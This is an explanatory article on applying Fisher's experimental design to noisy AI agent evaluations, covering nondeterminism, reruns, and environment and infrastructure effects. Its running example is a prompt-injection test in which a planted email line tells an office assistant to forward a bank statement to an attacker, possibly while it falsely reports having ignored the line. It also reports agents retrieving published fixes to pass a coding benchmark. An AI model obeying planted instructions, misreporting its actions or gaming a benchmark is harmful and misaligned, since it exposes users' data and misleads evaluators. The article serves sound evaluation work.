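# Controlling nuisance variation in evaluations of AI agents with classical experimental design

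## Agent evaluations, nuisance factors and the principles of experimental design

An agent evaluation is a test in which an AI model takes many steps, using tools in an environment, and a scorer judges the outcome. Companies and outside testers run these evaluations to learn what an agent can do and, in safety work, how often it does something it should not, such as leaking a password or obeying a stranger. The score depends on the agent, but also on the random numbers used to generate the model's replies, the machine that serves the model, files left over from an earlier run, the time of day, and the order in which the prompt lists the tools. Statisticians have dealt with such unwanted variation since the 1920s, when Ronald Fisher worked out how to compare fertilizers on fields with uneven soil. Their methods are called experimental design, and most of the vocabulary applies directly to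 agents.

### One test from start to finish

In a prompt injection attack, somebody hides instructions in material that the agent will read, hoping the agent will follow them as if they came from its user. In an invented example, the agent is an office assistant with four tools: list the inbox, open an email, send an email, and add a calendar entry. Its environment is a simulated mailbox. The user wants the date of the landlord's inspection put in the calendar. The tester has added a line to one of the landlord's emails that tells any assistant reading it to forward the latest bank statement to an outside address.

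The harness, the software that runs the test, first builds a fresh copy of the mailbox. It then sends the model the user's request and a description of each tool. The model replies with a tool call, such as a request to list the inbox. The harness carries out the call and sends back the result, and the model makes its next call. This loop continues until the model reports that it has finished or reaches a step limit. The trajectory is the full record of messages, tool calls and replies from the environment. After the loop ends, a short program searches the simulated outbox for a message to the attacker's address with the statement attached, and records whether the attack succeeded. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of successful attacks over a few hundred such test cases.

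The outbox is better evidence than the agent's closing message, which may be false. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide by engineers at the AI company Anthropic, separates the transcript of a run from its outcome, the final state of the environment. A flight-booking agent may write that it has booked the flight, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database. Similarly, the office assistant could tell its user that it ignored a suspicious instruction after sending the statement anyway. Some cases remain unclear even after checking the outbox. The agent might draft the message and never send it, or send the attacker a polite refusal that quotes the account balance. The tester must write a rule for such cases or give the trajectory to a judge, often a second language model with a rubric. Anthropic lists non-determinism among the weaknesses of model-based graders.

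A question-and-answer benchmark leaves the evaluator fewer choices than an agent test does. Epoch AI, a research organization that runs benchmarks on many models, uses the multiple-choice test GPQA-Diamond as its example. The questions and the four options are the same for everybody, so the evaluator chooses only a prompt template, the sampling settings (how random the model's replies are) and a way to extract the answer. An agent test involves all of those choices and adds the scaffold, which is the part of the harness that gives the model its tools and runs the loop, the environment, and sometimes another model that plays the user. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, observes that people commonly evaluate coding agents as models but deploy them as systems, whose reliability also depends on factors like memory, permissions and resource allocation.

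These parts affect one another because each tool result feeds into the next decision. If the assistant opens the landlord's newest email first, finds the date and stops, it may never read the planted line. The program then records a failed attack, even though neither the model nor any defense resisted it. If the assistant opens the oldest email first, it may read the planted line at its second step. This can't happen with a multiple-choice question, because the model always receives the whole question.

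### Treatment factors and nuisance factors

Suppose the tester wants to know whether a filter that screens incoming email for hidden instructions lowers the ASR. The treatment factor is what the evaluation sets out to compare, in this case the filter being on or off. A nuisance factor is anything else that can change a verdict but is not part of the claim under test. *Randomized block designs*, a page in the engineering statistics handbook of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), lists as examples the operator who prepared a treatment, the time of day and the room temperature. It adds that all experiments have such factors and that the experimenter has to decide which ones are worth controlling.

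Whether a factor is a nuisance depends on the claim being tested. If the claim is that the filter works, the company that hosts the model is a nuisance factor. If the claim is that one host serves the model less safely than another, the host is the treatment factor and the filter should be held constant.

The scaffold can be a nuisance factor or part of what is being tested, depending on the purpose of the evaluation. Epoch AI considers one standardized scaffold, held constant across models, usually enough for comparing them, but assessing the best that current systems can do requires testing leading products with their own scaffolds. Anthropic treats the scaffold as part of the agent in general, so that evaluating "an agent" means evaluating the harness and the model working together. A reader told only that a model "has an ASR of 12%" cannot tell whether the number supports a claim about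 the model or about the model and scaffold together.

The wording of the attack is a harder case because a claim about resistance to prompt injection in general covers wordings that nobody has tried yet. A tester who uses a single wording throughout removes a source of variation but also limits the claim to that wording. Holding any other factor constant limits the claim in the same way.

### Noise and confounding

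Some nuisance factors only add noise. They shift the verdict in different directions from run to run, regardless of the treatment, so their effect averages out over enough runs. Other nuisance factors are confounded with the treatment factor, which means that they vary together with it and their effects cannot be separated from its effect, even with more runs.

Suppose the undefended agent runs on server 1 and the agent with the filter runs on server 2, because that is where the engineers happened to install it. Server 2 has a tighter limit on the length of replies, which cuts some runs short before the agent reaches the planted line. The filter has no effect, so the true ASR for either agent is 30% on server 1 and 20% on server 2.

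NIST writes a measurement in an experiment with one treatment factor and one nuisance factor as a sum:

Y = μ + T + B + random error

Here μ is the overall mean, T the effect of the treatment, and B the effect of the nuisance factor, in this case the server. Subtract the undefended agent's average from the defended agent's, and μ cancels:

difference = (T with filter − T without) + (B on server 2 − B on server 1) + average error

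The first bracket is zero and the second is −10 percentage points. With 100 independent runs per agent, the standard error of the difference (the typical size of its chance error) is √(0.3 × 0.7/100 + 0.2 × 0.8/100), or about 6 points, and a careful tester might not draw a conclusion. With 10,000 runs per agent, the standard error falls to about 0.6 points. The estimate is now close to −10, and the tester wrongly reports that the filter stops a third of all successful attacks. The extra runs reduced the error term but did not change the server term. If both agents had run on both servers, attacks would have succeeded against each agent about 30% of the time on the first server and about 20% on the second.

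Agricultural researchers faced the same problem in the nineteenth century. In 1843 John Lawes and Henry Gilbert planned an experiment comparing fertilizers for winter wheat on Broadbalk field, on the Rothamsted estate in England. They applied each treatment to one long strip of land and divided the strips crosswise into plots. Rothamsted appointed Fisher in 1919 to make sense of the accumulated records, and Webster and Lark (2018), in *Analysis of variance in soil research*, explain why the many plots were of limited use to him. All the plots with one treatment lay in a single strip, so a difference between strips could have come from the fertilizer or from the ground. Extra plots in the same strip could not separate the two effects, just as extra runs of an agent on the same server cannot separate the agent's effect from the server's.

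### Fisher's three principles

Fisher's answer was to combine replication, randomization and blocking. The best-known account is his book *The Design of Experiments* (1935), but the ideas are about a decade older. He later described *The arrangement of field experiments* (Fisher, 1926) as a first attempt to set out the principles. Speed (1990), in *Introduction to "The Arrangement of Field Experiments"*, remarks that Fisher could not then have pointed to a single experiment successfully designed and analyzed in this way. Fisher had tried the ideas out on other people's harvest data.

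Yields can vary widely across a field that looks uniform. *Principles of Plot Experimentation in Relation to the Statistical Interpretation* (Fisher, 1932) describes an acre of wheat that Mercer and Hall had picked for its uniformity, treated alike throughout and harvested in 500 small plots. Even after smoothing, yields ranged from about 27 bushels per acre in the poor areas to about 37 in the good ones. Neighboring plots also had more similar yields than distant ones.

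Replication means repeating a run independently under the same declared conditions. For Fisher, it both reduces the error of a comparison and provides an estimate of that error. A single run per agent gives no such estimate. Anthropic warns that trials are not independent when several fail because of one shared limitation, such as too little memory. Twenty runs that all fail because the same disk is full are closer to one observation than to twenty.

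Randomization assigns treatments, or levels of a nuisance factor, to runs by chance. Fisher (1925), in *Statistical Methods for Research Workers*, illustrated it with 20 strips of land and five treatments, labeled A to E, with four strips for each. He shuffled 20 cards and assigned the letters in the order of the cards. The yields came from a trial in which every strip had received the same treatment, so the five "treatments" could differ only because of the soil, and Fisher could compare his estimate of error with the true value. The standard deviation of all 20 strips works out to 123.5. The estimate from the shuffled layout, which uses only differences between strips with the same letter, was 124.1.

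A regular layout gives no such assurance, because its pattern may coincide with a pattern in the soil. The equivalent in an agent evaluation would be a harness that always runs the undefended agent before the defended one, so that the defended agent always benefits from data the undefended agent left in a cache.

The assignment must also be randomized separately for each pair. The 1935 book discusses pairs of plants that share a pot, one from cross-fertilized seed and one from self-fertilized seed. Fisher supposes that a single coin toss put all the crossed plants on the west side of their pots. Better light or gentler air on that side would then favor every one of them. The estimate of error would not reflect this bias, because it is based on variation between pairs and the bias is in the same direction in every pair. Using a single coin toss to decide which agent gets which server has the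 same defect.

Blocking means comparing treatments within groups of runs that share the same level of a nuisance factor; with two runs per group it is pairing. Fisher went on to divide his 20 strips into four blocks of five neighbors, with each treatment once in every block and in random order within it. Differences between blocks then dropped out of the comparison, and the remaining error variance fell to about 55% of its earlier value, with no extra land. (More elaborate layouts, such as Latin squares, extend the idea to two nuisance factors at once.)

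Blocking also removes the worry that a large experiment will give a worse comparison because conditions vary more across its many servers and days. Fisher points out that only the things being compared need similar conditions. In the email test, the runs with and without the filter should use the same test case on the same server at nearly the same time. The next test case can run on another server the next day without making the comparison worse.

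The NIST handbook summarizes this as "Block what you can, randomize what you cannot." Its example is a semiconductor plant comparing four dosages of a material on twelve wafers, when no two furnace runs are alike. Processing all twelve wafers in one run would eliminate the problem, but production wafers have priority, so only a few experimental wafers fit in each run. Processing one wafer per run, in random order, avoids bias but adds all the variation between runs to the error. The blocked design uses three runs, each with four wafers, one for each dosage. The handbook recommends blocking on a few of the most important nuisance factors and randomizing to address the rest.

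Speed objects that Fisher's principles govern the error within one experiment, which in farming is often far smaller than the variation between years or places. The same objection applies to agents. A well-blocked test of the email filter, run in one week on two servers, can give a sound estimate for that week and those servers, but it does not show whether the filter will do as well after the provider's next update.

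### The nuisance factors in an agent evaluation

Testers control some of these factors more than others. Epoch AI notes that they control the prompts and the scaffold, but have much less control over what happens when they access the model through a third-party service. A rerun with the same declared settings also resamples some factors and leaves others unchanged.

| Nuisance factor | Where it enters | Who sets it | Does a rerun redraw it? |
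|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling seed | Random choice of each token (word or word fragment) in a reply | The tester, if the provider offers the setting; otherwise chance | Yes, unless the tester fixes the seed |
| Inference | Computation of each reply on a serving instance (one running copy of the model on particular hardware and software) | The provider, or a tester who hosts the model | In part: machine and load may change, software usually stays |
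| Tools | Results, errors and delays during the run | The tester for simulated tools; outside services for live ones | Simulated: usually no. Live: often |
| Environment state | Files, messages and caches present at the start | The tester, through the reset between runs | No after a full reset; otherwise leftovers carry over |
| Time | Server load, live web content, model updates | The tester picks the hour; others decide what changes | Barely in an immediate rerun; more after days or weeks |
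| Order and wording | Prompt, tool list, evidence that the agent reads | The tester | No, unless the harness shuffles them |
| Judge | Scoring after the run | The tester picks the judge and rubric; chance affects a model judge's replies | The replies, yes; the judge and rubric, no |

An error estimate from immediate reruns therefore includes variation from the seed, some of the variation from inference and perhaps variation in the judge's replies. It omits variation from the prompt's wording and the choice of judge, because every rerun uses the same prompt and judge. If both agents share them, the result holds for that prompt and judge but may not hold for others. A prompt or judge that differs between the agents is a confounder, like the server.

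## Why identical runs of an agent give different results

Two runs of the office assistant can start from the same mailbox, request, tool list and settings and still end differently. The language model usually samples its words at random. Servers also round numbers differently from one moment to the next, and tools may return different results. Each step depends on everything before it, so a small early difference can change the rest of the run.

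### Random choice of tokens

A language model writes one token at a time. At each position it computes a score z for every token in its vocabulary, and the serving software turns the scores into probabilities:

probability of token i = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

T is the temperature. Suppose only two tokens have a real chance of being chosen, with scores of 2 and 1. The first token's probability is 73% at a temperature of 1 and 88% at 0.5, and it approaches 100% as T approaches zero. At a temperature setting of 0, the software therefore always takes the token with the highest score (greedy decoding). At any higher setting, it uses a random number generator to choose.

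A reply several hundred tokens long involves many close choices between possible next tokens, so two runs with different random numbers rarely produce the same text. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that fixing the random number generator's seed controls only the sampling. It doesn't affect rounding, which can change the model's scores for the tokens.

### Rounding and other people's requests

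Computers store a model's token scores with a limited number of digits, so the result of a long sum depends on the order of the additions. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 article from Thinking Machines Lab, gives a simple example. Adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, because the stored number has too few digits to include the 0.1. Subtracting 10²⁰ from itself first and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. A model's scores come from sums with thousands of terms. The rounding differences are tiny, but when two tokens have almost equal scores, they can change which one scores higher.

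Thinking Machines Lab attributes the changing order to batching. To save time, a server processes requests from several users together, and its kernels (the low-level programs that do the arithmetic) split up their sums differently for large and small batches. The reply a tester gets therefore depends on how many other people are using the server at that moment. Another common explanation is that the many cores of a graphics processor (GPU) finish their work in an unpredictable sequence. The lab considers this wrong for ordinary inference, because multiplying the same two matrices on a GPU 1,000 times gives exactly the same bits each time.

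To measure the effect, the company gave the model Qwen3-235B the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different replies. The replies matched for the first 102 tokens and first differed at Feynman's birthplace, which 992 gave as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". After the company switched to kernels that add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size, all 1,000 replies were identical. This is strong evidence for the explanation, since only the kernels had changed.

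Hardware and caching also affect rounding. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) compared greedy decoding across 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size, and found that accuracy varied between them. It recommends 32-bit numbers, which are rounded less coarsely than the usual 16-bit ones. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) examined prefix caching, in which a server reuses stored calculations for text it has already processed. It found that caching could still change the output when requests were sent one at a time, so that none shared a batch. Caching is often possible in agent runs because the harness sends the growing conversation back to the model at every step.

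Providers could remove much of this variation but seldom do, mainly because doing so slows the model down. In the Thinking Machines Lab test, a job that took 26 seconds with standard kernels took 42 seconds with the improved deterministic version. *LLM-42* (2026) reports that on a shared server, a single request that needs determinism forces the whole batch through the slower kernels, and throughput fell by 56%. The slowdown is shrinking, however. *Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports batch-invariant serving at 1.04 to 1.17 times the standard latency, compared with 1.67 to 10.3 times for existing deterministic modes. A tester who hosts an open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download) now has little reason to accept batch effects.

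### From one token to a different outcome

A language model chooses each token based on the tokens before it, so a single changed token alters the scores of all later tokens. In an agent, it can also alter a tool call and therefore the tool's output. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, traced one such case on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues in which automated tests judge the agent's code. The model Qwen3-32B tried twice, at temperature 0, to add a method to a class in the web framework Django. The reasoning in the two runs was identical for 93 tokens, after which one run continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". The first run then searched a single file and the second a whole directory. The first put the new method in the wrong place and broke the file's syntax, while the second found the right place and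 passed the tests.

Runs usually split even earlier than this. For the coding model DeepSWE-preview in a simple scaffold, Bjarnason and colleagues found that the median first difference between two runs came at token 5 at the recommended temperature of 1.0. Even with greedy decoding (temperature 0), it came at token 56. In both cases, nearly the whole trajectory was still to come.

Tools can also make identical runs diverge. A live web search may return a new page, or a test program may print a slightly different running time, and the model reads these as input. A simulated environment can prevent this. *ContractBench* (2026), which tests how agents handle expiring data and rate limits, uses a simulated clock and fixed seeds so that the environment behaves the same way in every run. Repeated runs still disagreed with the models at temperature 0, but eight tasks accounted for most of the variation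 and the other 25 were essentially deterministic. In the variable tasks, the timing of the agent's actions decided the result. Runs that produce different text can still receive the same verdict, since many routes can lead to the same outcome.

More steps seem to give small differences more chances to matter. *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (Liu, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reports results for five models run with ten seeds each on a tool-calling benchmark. Scores deviated by up to about 3% on multi-turn tasks but hardly changed on single-turn tasks. *Noise Floor Audit for Agent Benchmarks* (Chen, Qian and colleagues, 2026) likewise reports that single-turn reruns were nearly deterministic.

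### Ten runs of the same benchmark

Bjarnason and colleagues made the largest direct measurement of run-to-run variation in agents. They tested three models in two scaffolds, their own minimal nano-agent and the more elaborate R2E-Gym. They ran each pair at the temperature its developers recommend and at temperature 0, which makes 12 configurations. They ran each configuration ten times on all 500 tasks, producing 60,000 trajectories. The table shows the mean share of solved tasks and the standard deviation (SD) between runs, in percentage points.

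| Model | Scaffold | Recommended temperature: mean ± SD | Temperature 0: mean ± SD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | nano-agent | 16.4 ± 0.7 | 16.4 ± 1.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | R2E-Gym | 23.9 ± 1.4 | 22.3 ± 1.8 |
| DeepSWE-preview | nano-agent | 31.4 ± 1.0 | 20.4 ± 1.0 |
| DeepSWE-preview | R2E-Gym | 34.4 ± 1.5 | 19.2 ± 1.5 |
| Devstral-2 | nano-agent | 63.5 ± 1.1 | 63.8 ± 1.6 |
| Devstral-2 | R2E-Gym | 34.9 ± 1.5 | 35.4 ± 1.7 |

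Within a configuration, the best and worst of the ten runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. A paper that reports one run per agent could therefore show a gain of two or three points where none exists. Scores varied both for the two models the researchers hosted themselves and for Devstral-2, which they accessed through its developer's API, so a fault in one serving setup is unlikely to explain the variation.

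Temperature 0 did not reduce the spread in any configuration. The spread was larger in four of the six pairs, but these increases may be chance, because a standard deviation from ten runs is uncertain by about a quarter. DeepSWE-preview in nano-agent also solved fewer tasks at temperature 0, 20.4% compared with 31.4% at its recommended temperature. A tester who sets the temperature to 0 to reduce noise may therefore measure a noticeably different agent from the one people use.

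Two further measures describe how much an agent's success depends on luck. The first, pass@k, is the probability that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds. The second, pass^k, is the probability that all k succeed. If a task has success probability p and the attempts are independent, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ and pass^k = pᵏ

and the benchmark score is the average over tasks. With m recorded runs of a task, c of them successful, the researchers estimate pass@k as 1 − C(m − c, k)/C(m, k) and pass^k as C(c, k)/C(m, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. A task with six successes in ten runs thus has a pass@5 of 100%, because any five runs include a success, but a pass^5 of only 6/252, or 2.4%.

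DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym solved 34.4% of tasks in a single attempt (pass@1), 52.9% in at least one of five attempts (pass@5) and 15.5% in all five (pass^5). Five attempts would therefore include both a success and a failure on 37.4% of tasks. Devstral-2 in nano-agent was steadier, with a pass@5 of 76.2% and a pass^5 of 49.1%, so its results would be mixed on 27.1% of tasks. The largest gain from pass@1 to pass@5 in any configuration was 24.9 points.

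In a security test, "success" means that the attack worked, which changes what the two measures mean. An attack that works 10% of the time has a pass@5 of 41%, so an attacker who can send five emails instead of one is much more likely to succeed than the single-run ASR suggests.

Identical runs of an agent vary even when they are scored on a finer scale than pass or fail. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026), in *Identical Runs, Different Results*, gave agents one task, improving a program that predicts flight delays, and scored each result on a million flights the agents never saw. They ran six pairings of agent and model 52 times each. The median standard deviation between runs of the same pairing was 0.0107 on the score they used, larger than the 0.0095 gap between the best and worst pairing averages. Comparisons based on three runs put the weaker pairing ahead 28% to 44% of the time. Retraining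 the same delivered program changed its score by no more than about 0.0002, so scoring did not cause the variation. The hosted models may have contributed, because their builds and routing could change during the experiment without the researchers knowing.

### Changed verdicts in security tests

Rerun disagreement is the share of verdicts that change when a tester repeats a run with the same declared settings. If an attack succeeds on a given case with probability p, and the two runs are independent, the first succeeds and the second fails with probability p(1 − p). The reverse is equally likely, so the runs disagree with probability 2p(1 − p). This is zero when the attack always or never works and peaks at 50% when p is one half.

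Bounite and Iklassov (2026), in *Attributing Security Outcomes in LLM-Agent Evaluations*, measured how often rerunning an agent changed the verdict, mainly on Agent Security Bench, whose 400 cases offer an agent its normal tools plus one from an attacker. When they hosted seven open-weight models on a server that handled one request at a time, with greedy decoding and no prefix caching, exact repeats on the same serving instance changed no verdicts. With ordinary batching, repeats changed 1.4% to 6.3% of the verdicts for four agents. Through production interfaces, they changed 13.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash and 8.1% for Gemini 4 Argon. On 35 cases from another benchmark, AgentDojo, repeats changed no verdicts for either Gemini model but changed 10 for a third hosted model, K2-Horizon-375B. A tester therefore can't assume that the rate measured on one benchmark applies to another.

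Even if repeated runs on one server agree perfectly, runs on another may differ. In a test of Llama-3.1-8B, two serving instances with identical settings disagreed on 116 of 397 verdicts, or 29%, although each gave the same verdicts every time. One had compiled its plan for the arithmetic afresh and the other had loaded it from a cache. Bounite and Iklassov think that the two instances chose different kernels and so rounded differently, but they did not isolate the cause. Moving to a second machine changed fewer verdicts for other models, with 4 of 400 changing for Llama-3.1-70B and 23 of 400 for Gemma-3-27B. Merely restarting the server between the undefended and the defended runs may therefore confound the instance with the defense, as in the earlier example with two servers.

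Most prompt injection benchmarks label each case from a single run. To test how reliable these labels are, Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Window Is in the Reasoning*, replayed AgentDojo episodes exactly up to the point where the agent reads the planted instruction, then let the agent continue several times. For agents that act without writing out their reasoning first, two continuations usually got the same label (in 90% to 99% of cases for three of the model families). With reasoning switched on, agreement was between 65% and 94%, so up to 35% of single-run labels would change on a rerun from that point. A complete rerun could also change the earlier steps, including whether the agent reads the planted text at all.

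The researchers then measured how much of the outcome is already settled when the agent reads the instruction. They split the variance of the verdicts into a part between these starting points and a part within them. For Qwen3-8B, 91% of the variance lay between starting points without reasoning, and 62% with it. Using the reasoning mode's sampling settings without the reasoning left this share almost unchanged, so the settings did not cause the drop. The length of the reasoning was not enough to explain it either. On the banking tasks, an attack that openly told the agent to ignore its instructions led to about as much reasoning as one that posed as the user, but reduced the share much less. Jia and colleagues suggest that an agent's response varies more when it faces two requests that both look legitimate, though they have not tested this directly.

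They also cut the reasoning partway through and let the model continue from there. In banking cases where the outcome could go either way, the first 30% of the reasoning accounted for about 36% of the remaining variance, and the first 70% accounted for 62%. The outcome becomes more predictable as the model writes, but late differences can still change it, so the first token at which two runs differ does not always determine the outcome.

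Reasoning does not make every agent less consistent, so a tester has to measure each agent's consistency. Repeated runs of Gemini 2.5 Flash agreed in 77% of cases without reasoning and 81% with it.

### Why a stable average hides changed verdicts

Despite these changed labels, the overall ASR in Jia and colleagues' tests was fairly steady, with a standard deviation between runs of 0.5 to 3.4 points, because changes in opposite directions cancel. If 27 attacks that failed in the first run succeed in the second, and 27 that succeeded now fail, 54 labels have changed but the ASR is the same.

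The size of the remaining noise follows from the disagreement formula. A single verdict with success probability p has variance p(1 − p), which is half the probability that two runs disagree. For n cases with K independent runs each, the variances add up, and the average has

variance = Σ p(1 − p) / (n²K) = D / (2nK)

where the sum runs over the cases and D is the mean disagreement between two runs. Bounite and Iklassov give an example in which the runs differ by a random shuffle of each case's tools, but the arithmetic is the same for plain reruns. Two runs of Llama-3.1-8B disagree on 13.6% of 400 cases, or about 54 verdicts. For one run the variance is 0.136/800 = 0.00017, and its square root is a standard deviation of 1.3 points. Averaging eight runs reduces this to 0.5 points. The difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of 1.8 points, or about seven cases, even though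 54 verdicts have changed.

The SWE-bench results allow a rough check of the formula. For DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym, five attempts gave mixed results on 37.4% of the tasks. Five attempts are between 1.875 and 2.5 times as likely as two to give mixed results, depending on the task's success probability p, so two runs should disagree on 15% to 20% of the tasks. For 500 tasks, the formula predicts a standard deviation of 1.2 to 1.4 points. The measured value was 1.5, which is close given that it comes from only ten runs.

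The formula assumes that the verdicts on different cases vary independently. If a single random choice affects every case at once, it can shift many verdicts in the same direction. When Bounite and Iklassov used one seed to set the order of the tools in all cases, the variance of the ASR was 1.7 times what the formula predicted. When each case had its own shuffle, the ratio was 0.9.

A small standard deviation is good news for anyone who wants only the average. *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026) repeated complete runs of two agents three times, with a fresh environment and a fresh simulated user each time, and found standard deviations of 1.2 and 0.7 points. The ranking of the models did not change. But similar stability can coexist with very unstable individual results. In *AgentLens* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, five runs of one model had an average quality score of 67.3 out of 100 and a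 standard deviation of only 0.94. Of the 32 test points, 15 passed every time, one failed every time, and 16 changed at least once. (That last share can only grow with more runs, whereas the disagreement between two runs has no such dependence on their number.)

Individual verdicts matter when a developer studies the attacks that a defense "stopped" or uses the verdicts as labels to train an attack detector. Many of the "stopped" attacks may be ones that would have failed on a rerun even without the defense. Variation between runs can also reverse small differences between averages. In the AgentDojo travel tasks, switching on reasoning lowered the average attack success rate (ASR) of Qwen3-8B by 4.6 points, but 14% of comparisons between single runs showed an increase.

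An agent can behave differently between runs even when the verdict on its work stays the same. In *Same Patient, Different Order*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) ran agents five times on each of 50 tasks in a simulated medical records system. An agent based on a small version of Llama-3.1-8B placed at least one order, such as a test or a prescription, on 43 of the tasks, and the set of orders differed between runs on all 43. On 28, it recorded a different code, value or dose. Yet on 22 of the 43, the benchmark gave the same verdict in all five runs, a fail each time. The model was weak and ran at a temperature of 0.7, so these rates are weak evidence about better agents, but a pass-or-fail score would not show such differences in any agent.

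## Environment state, tools and failed runs

The environment of an agent evaluation is everything the agent reads or changes through its tools, and the machine those tools run on. Its state includes files, databases, network access, anything left behind by earlier runs, and limits on memory, processor use and time. Two runs can differ in any of these even when the model, prompt and sampling settings are the same.

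### How the environment changes a verdict

If the harness for the office assistant does not empty the simulated outbox between runs, a message from one run can change the score of the next. The agent might send the bank statement to the attacker in the first run and ignore the planted instruction in the second, but the scoring program would find the old message and record a successful attack for both. *AlphaDiana* (2026), a system for testing agents on reasoning tasks, includes a reset in its definition of an environment because results would otherwise depend on the order of the tasks.

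A reset that looks complete can leave behind software and files from earlier runs. *Scientific Agents* (2026), which tested system prompts written for particular professions, ran its agents in containers (isolated software environments) on a cloud service. When the service reused a container, it cleared only the working directory and left installed packages and temporary files in place. Agents installed packages in 90 runs, so a later agent could have started with software that an earlier one had spent part of its 35 minutes installing.

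An agent may also find the answer in its files or on the internet. Cursor, which makes a code editor, examined runs on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Pro and found that the model Opus 4.8 Max had retrieved the published fix, rather than working it out, in 63% of its successes. Cursor then sealed the projects' version history and restricted internet access. Opus's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and that of Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. The gap between the two models grew from about 12 points to 19, so the open environment had distorted the comparison as well as the scores.

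A network connection also makes a test depend on other people's servers. Version 2.1 of Terminal-Bench (2026), a benchmark of command-line tasks for agents, repaired 28 of the 89 tasks in version 2.0. Nine of the repaired tasks relied on outside resources that had changed since the benchmark's release, even though the containers were frozen. Another eight had too little memory, time or other resources for at least one valid solution to finish consistently.

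Under a time limit, a slower machine could lower an agent's score even if the agent makes the same choices. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) analyzes Terminal-Bench results and reports that the weakest agents ran out of time more often than they finished with a wrong answer. The harness still scores whatever a timed-out agent has left behind, and 11.8% of those runs pass.

### Anthropic's experiment with memory and processor limits

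The best measurement of how infrastructure affects agents' scores is in Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, from February 2026. Anthropic had noticed that its Terminal-Bench 2.0 scores did not match the official leaderboard and that up to 6% of tasks were failing because of infrastructure errors, most of which were unrelated to the model's ability.

The cause was how Anthropic's cluster enforced each task's recommended resources. A container has a guaranteed allocation and a hard limit, and the system kills the container if it exceeds the limit. Anthropic had set both to the recommended value, so a brief memory spike could end a run. The leaderboard used a provider that let containers temporarily exceed the recommended value.

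Anthropic then ran the benchmark under six resource settings, from strict enforcement to no cap, with the same Claude model, harness and tasks. The infrastructure error rate fell from 5.8% under strict enforcement to 2.1% at three times the specified resources and 0.5% without a cap. The success rate was 6 percentage points higher without a cap than under strict enforcement (p < 0.01).

Between strict enforcement and three times the resources, errors fell by 3.7 points, but the change in the success rate could easily have been due to chance. Most of the runs that had crashed would have failed anyway. Beyond three times the resources, errors fell by only another 1.6 points, while the success rate rose by almost 4. Even if every run saved from an error had succeeded, that would explain at most 1.6 points of the rise. The rest must have come from agents succeeding in ways that the tighter limit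 had ruled out, such as installing large packages or running test suites that need a lot of memory.

On one task that involves fitting a Bayesian network (a type of statistical model), some models begin by installing the standard Python data science packages. Under a tight limit, the container runs out of memory during the installation, before the agent has written any code. Other models write the mathematics themselves with Python's standard library and need much less memory. A tight limit favors the second approach, while a generous one lets both succeed. A little spare memory prevents accidental crashes, but adding more changes which abilities the test measures.

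Anthropic recommends setting the guaranteed allocation and the hard limit separately, far enough apart to absorb spikes but close enough that scores at the two settings agree within noise. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a hard limit of three times the specification met this standard. Scores over this moderate range still differed by just under 2 points, as much as many leading models differ from each other, so agreement within noise does not mean that the effect is zero. Anthropic advises skepticism about leads of less than 3 points unless the configurations are documented and matched. The effect also depends on the benchmark. On 227 SWE-bench problems with ten attempts each, five times the memory raised the score by only 1.54 points.

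Terminal-Bench has since used this method to set the resources in version 4.0, which also gives every task an eight-hour time limit. The best models now rarely or never reach that limit, but it can still hold back other agents. Sonnet 5, which used more than three times as many tokens as Opus 5, sometimes reaches it.

Anthropic tested coding ability, but a memory limit could also confound a security test, as the reply limit on server 2 did in the earlier example. If the email filter used enough memory to cause more crashes, it would appear to stop attacks it had never examined.

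### Different scores after identical resets

Resetting the environment fully before each run removes differences in the starting state, which helps to show how much variation comes from the agent. In *SaaS-Bench*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) tested agents on 106 office tasks in 23 real, self-hosted business applications. They locked the software versions, settings and data, and restored the applications to the same initial state before every run. Even so, three runs of Claude Sonnet 4.6 on one task, handling an employee's grievance, scored 0, 0.214 and 0.679 out of 1. The best run completed the personnel records, both expenses and all three follow-up tasks, and failed only in the event-ticketing application.

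Shi and colleagues conclude that the environment cannot explain the variation between runs, because every run began from the same state. They attribute it to small differences in sampling when the agent chose which application to open or whether to retry a failed step. Their conclusion goes slightly too far, because a reset fixes the starting state but not the timing of later events. They also mention that such applications process some requests in the background and that the page on screen can lag behind the stored data. If the lag differs between two runs, the same click can show the agent different pages.

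A tester can check whether the environment varies between runs by replaying one run's recorded clicks several times from the same reset. Any difference in the final state must then come from the environment. Simulated environments with fixed seeds, such as the ten purpose-built websites in *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2026), rule out this variation by design.

In the grievance task, the agent's own choices are still the most likely cause of most of the spread. Bjarnason and colleagues found that runs of a model usually diverge within a few dozen tokens, and the same applications did not produce scattered scores for every agent. On an expense task, Qwen 3.6 Plus scored 0.80, 0.70 and 0.10, while Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro scored 0.10 all three times.

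### Resets, recorded replies and live tools

The reset method depends on the operating system. *OS-Omni* (2026), a benchmark that covers several operating systems, restores a saved copy of the whole virtual machine on Linux, clones a clean one on macOS, and resets the apps and device settings on Android. A reset may miss state outside the machine or container, such as an online account or a shared database. *When Is an Agent Evaluation Over?* (2026) reviewed the documentation of existing benchmarks and found that one benchmark clearly describes resetting its containers but gives no comparable evidence about state outside them.

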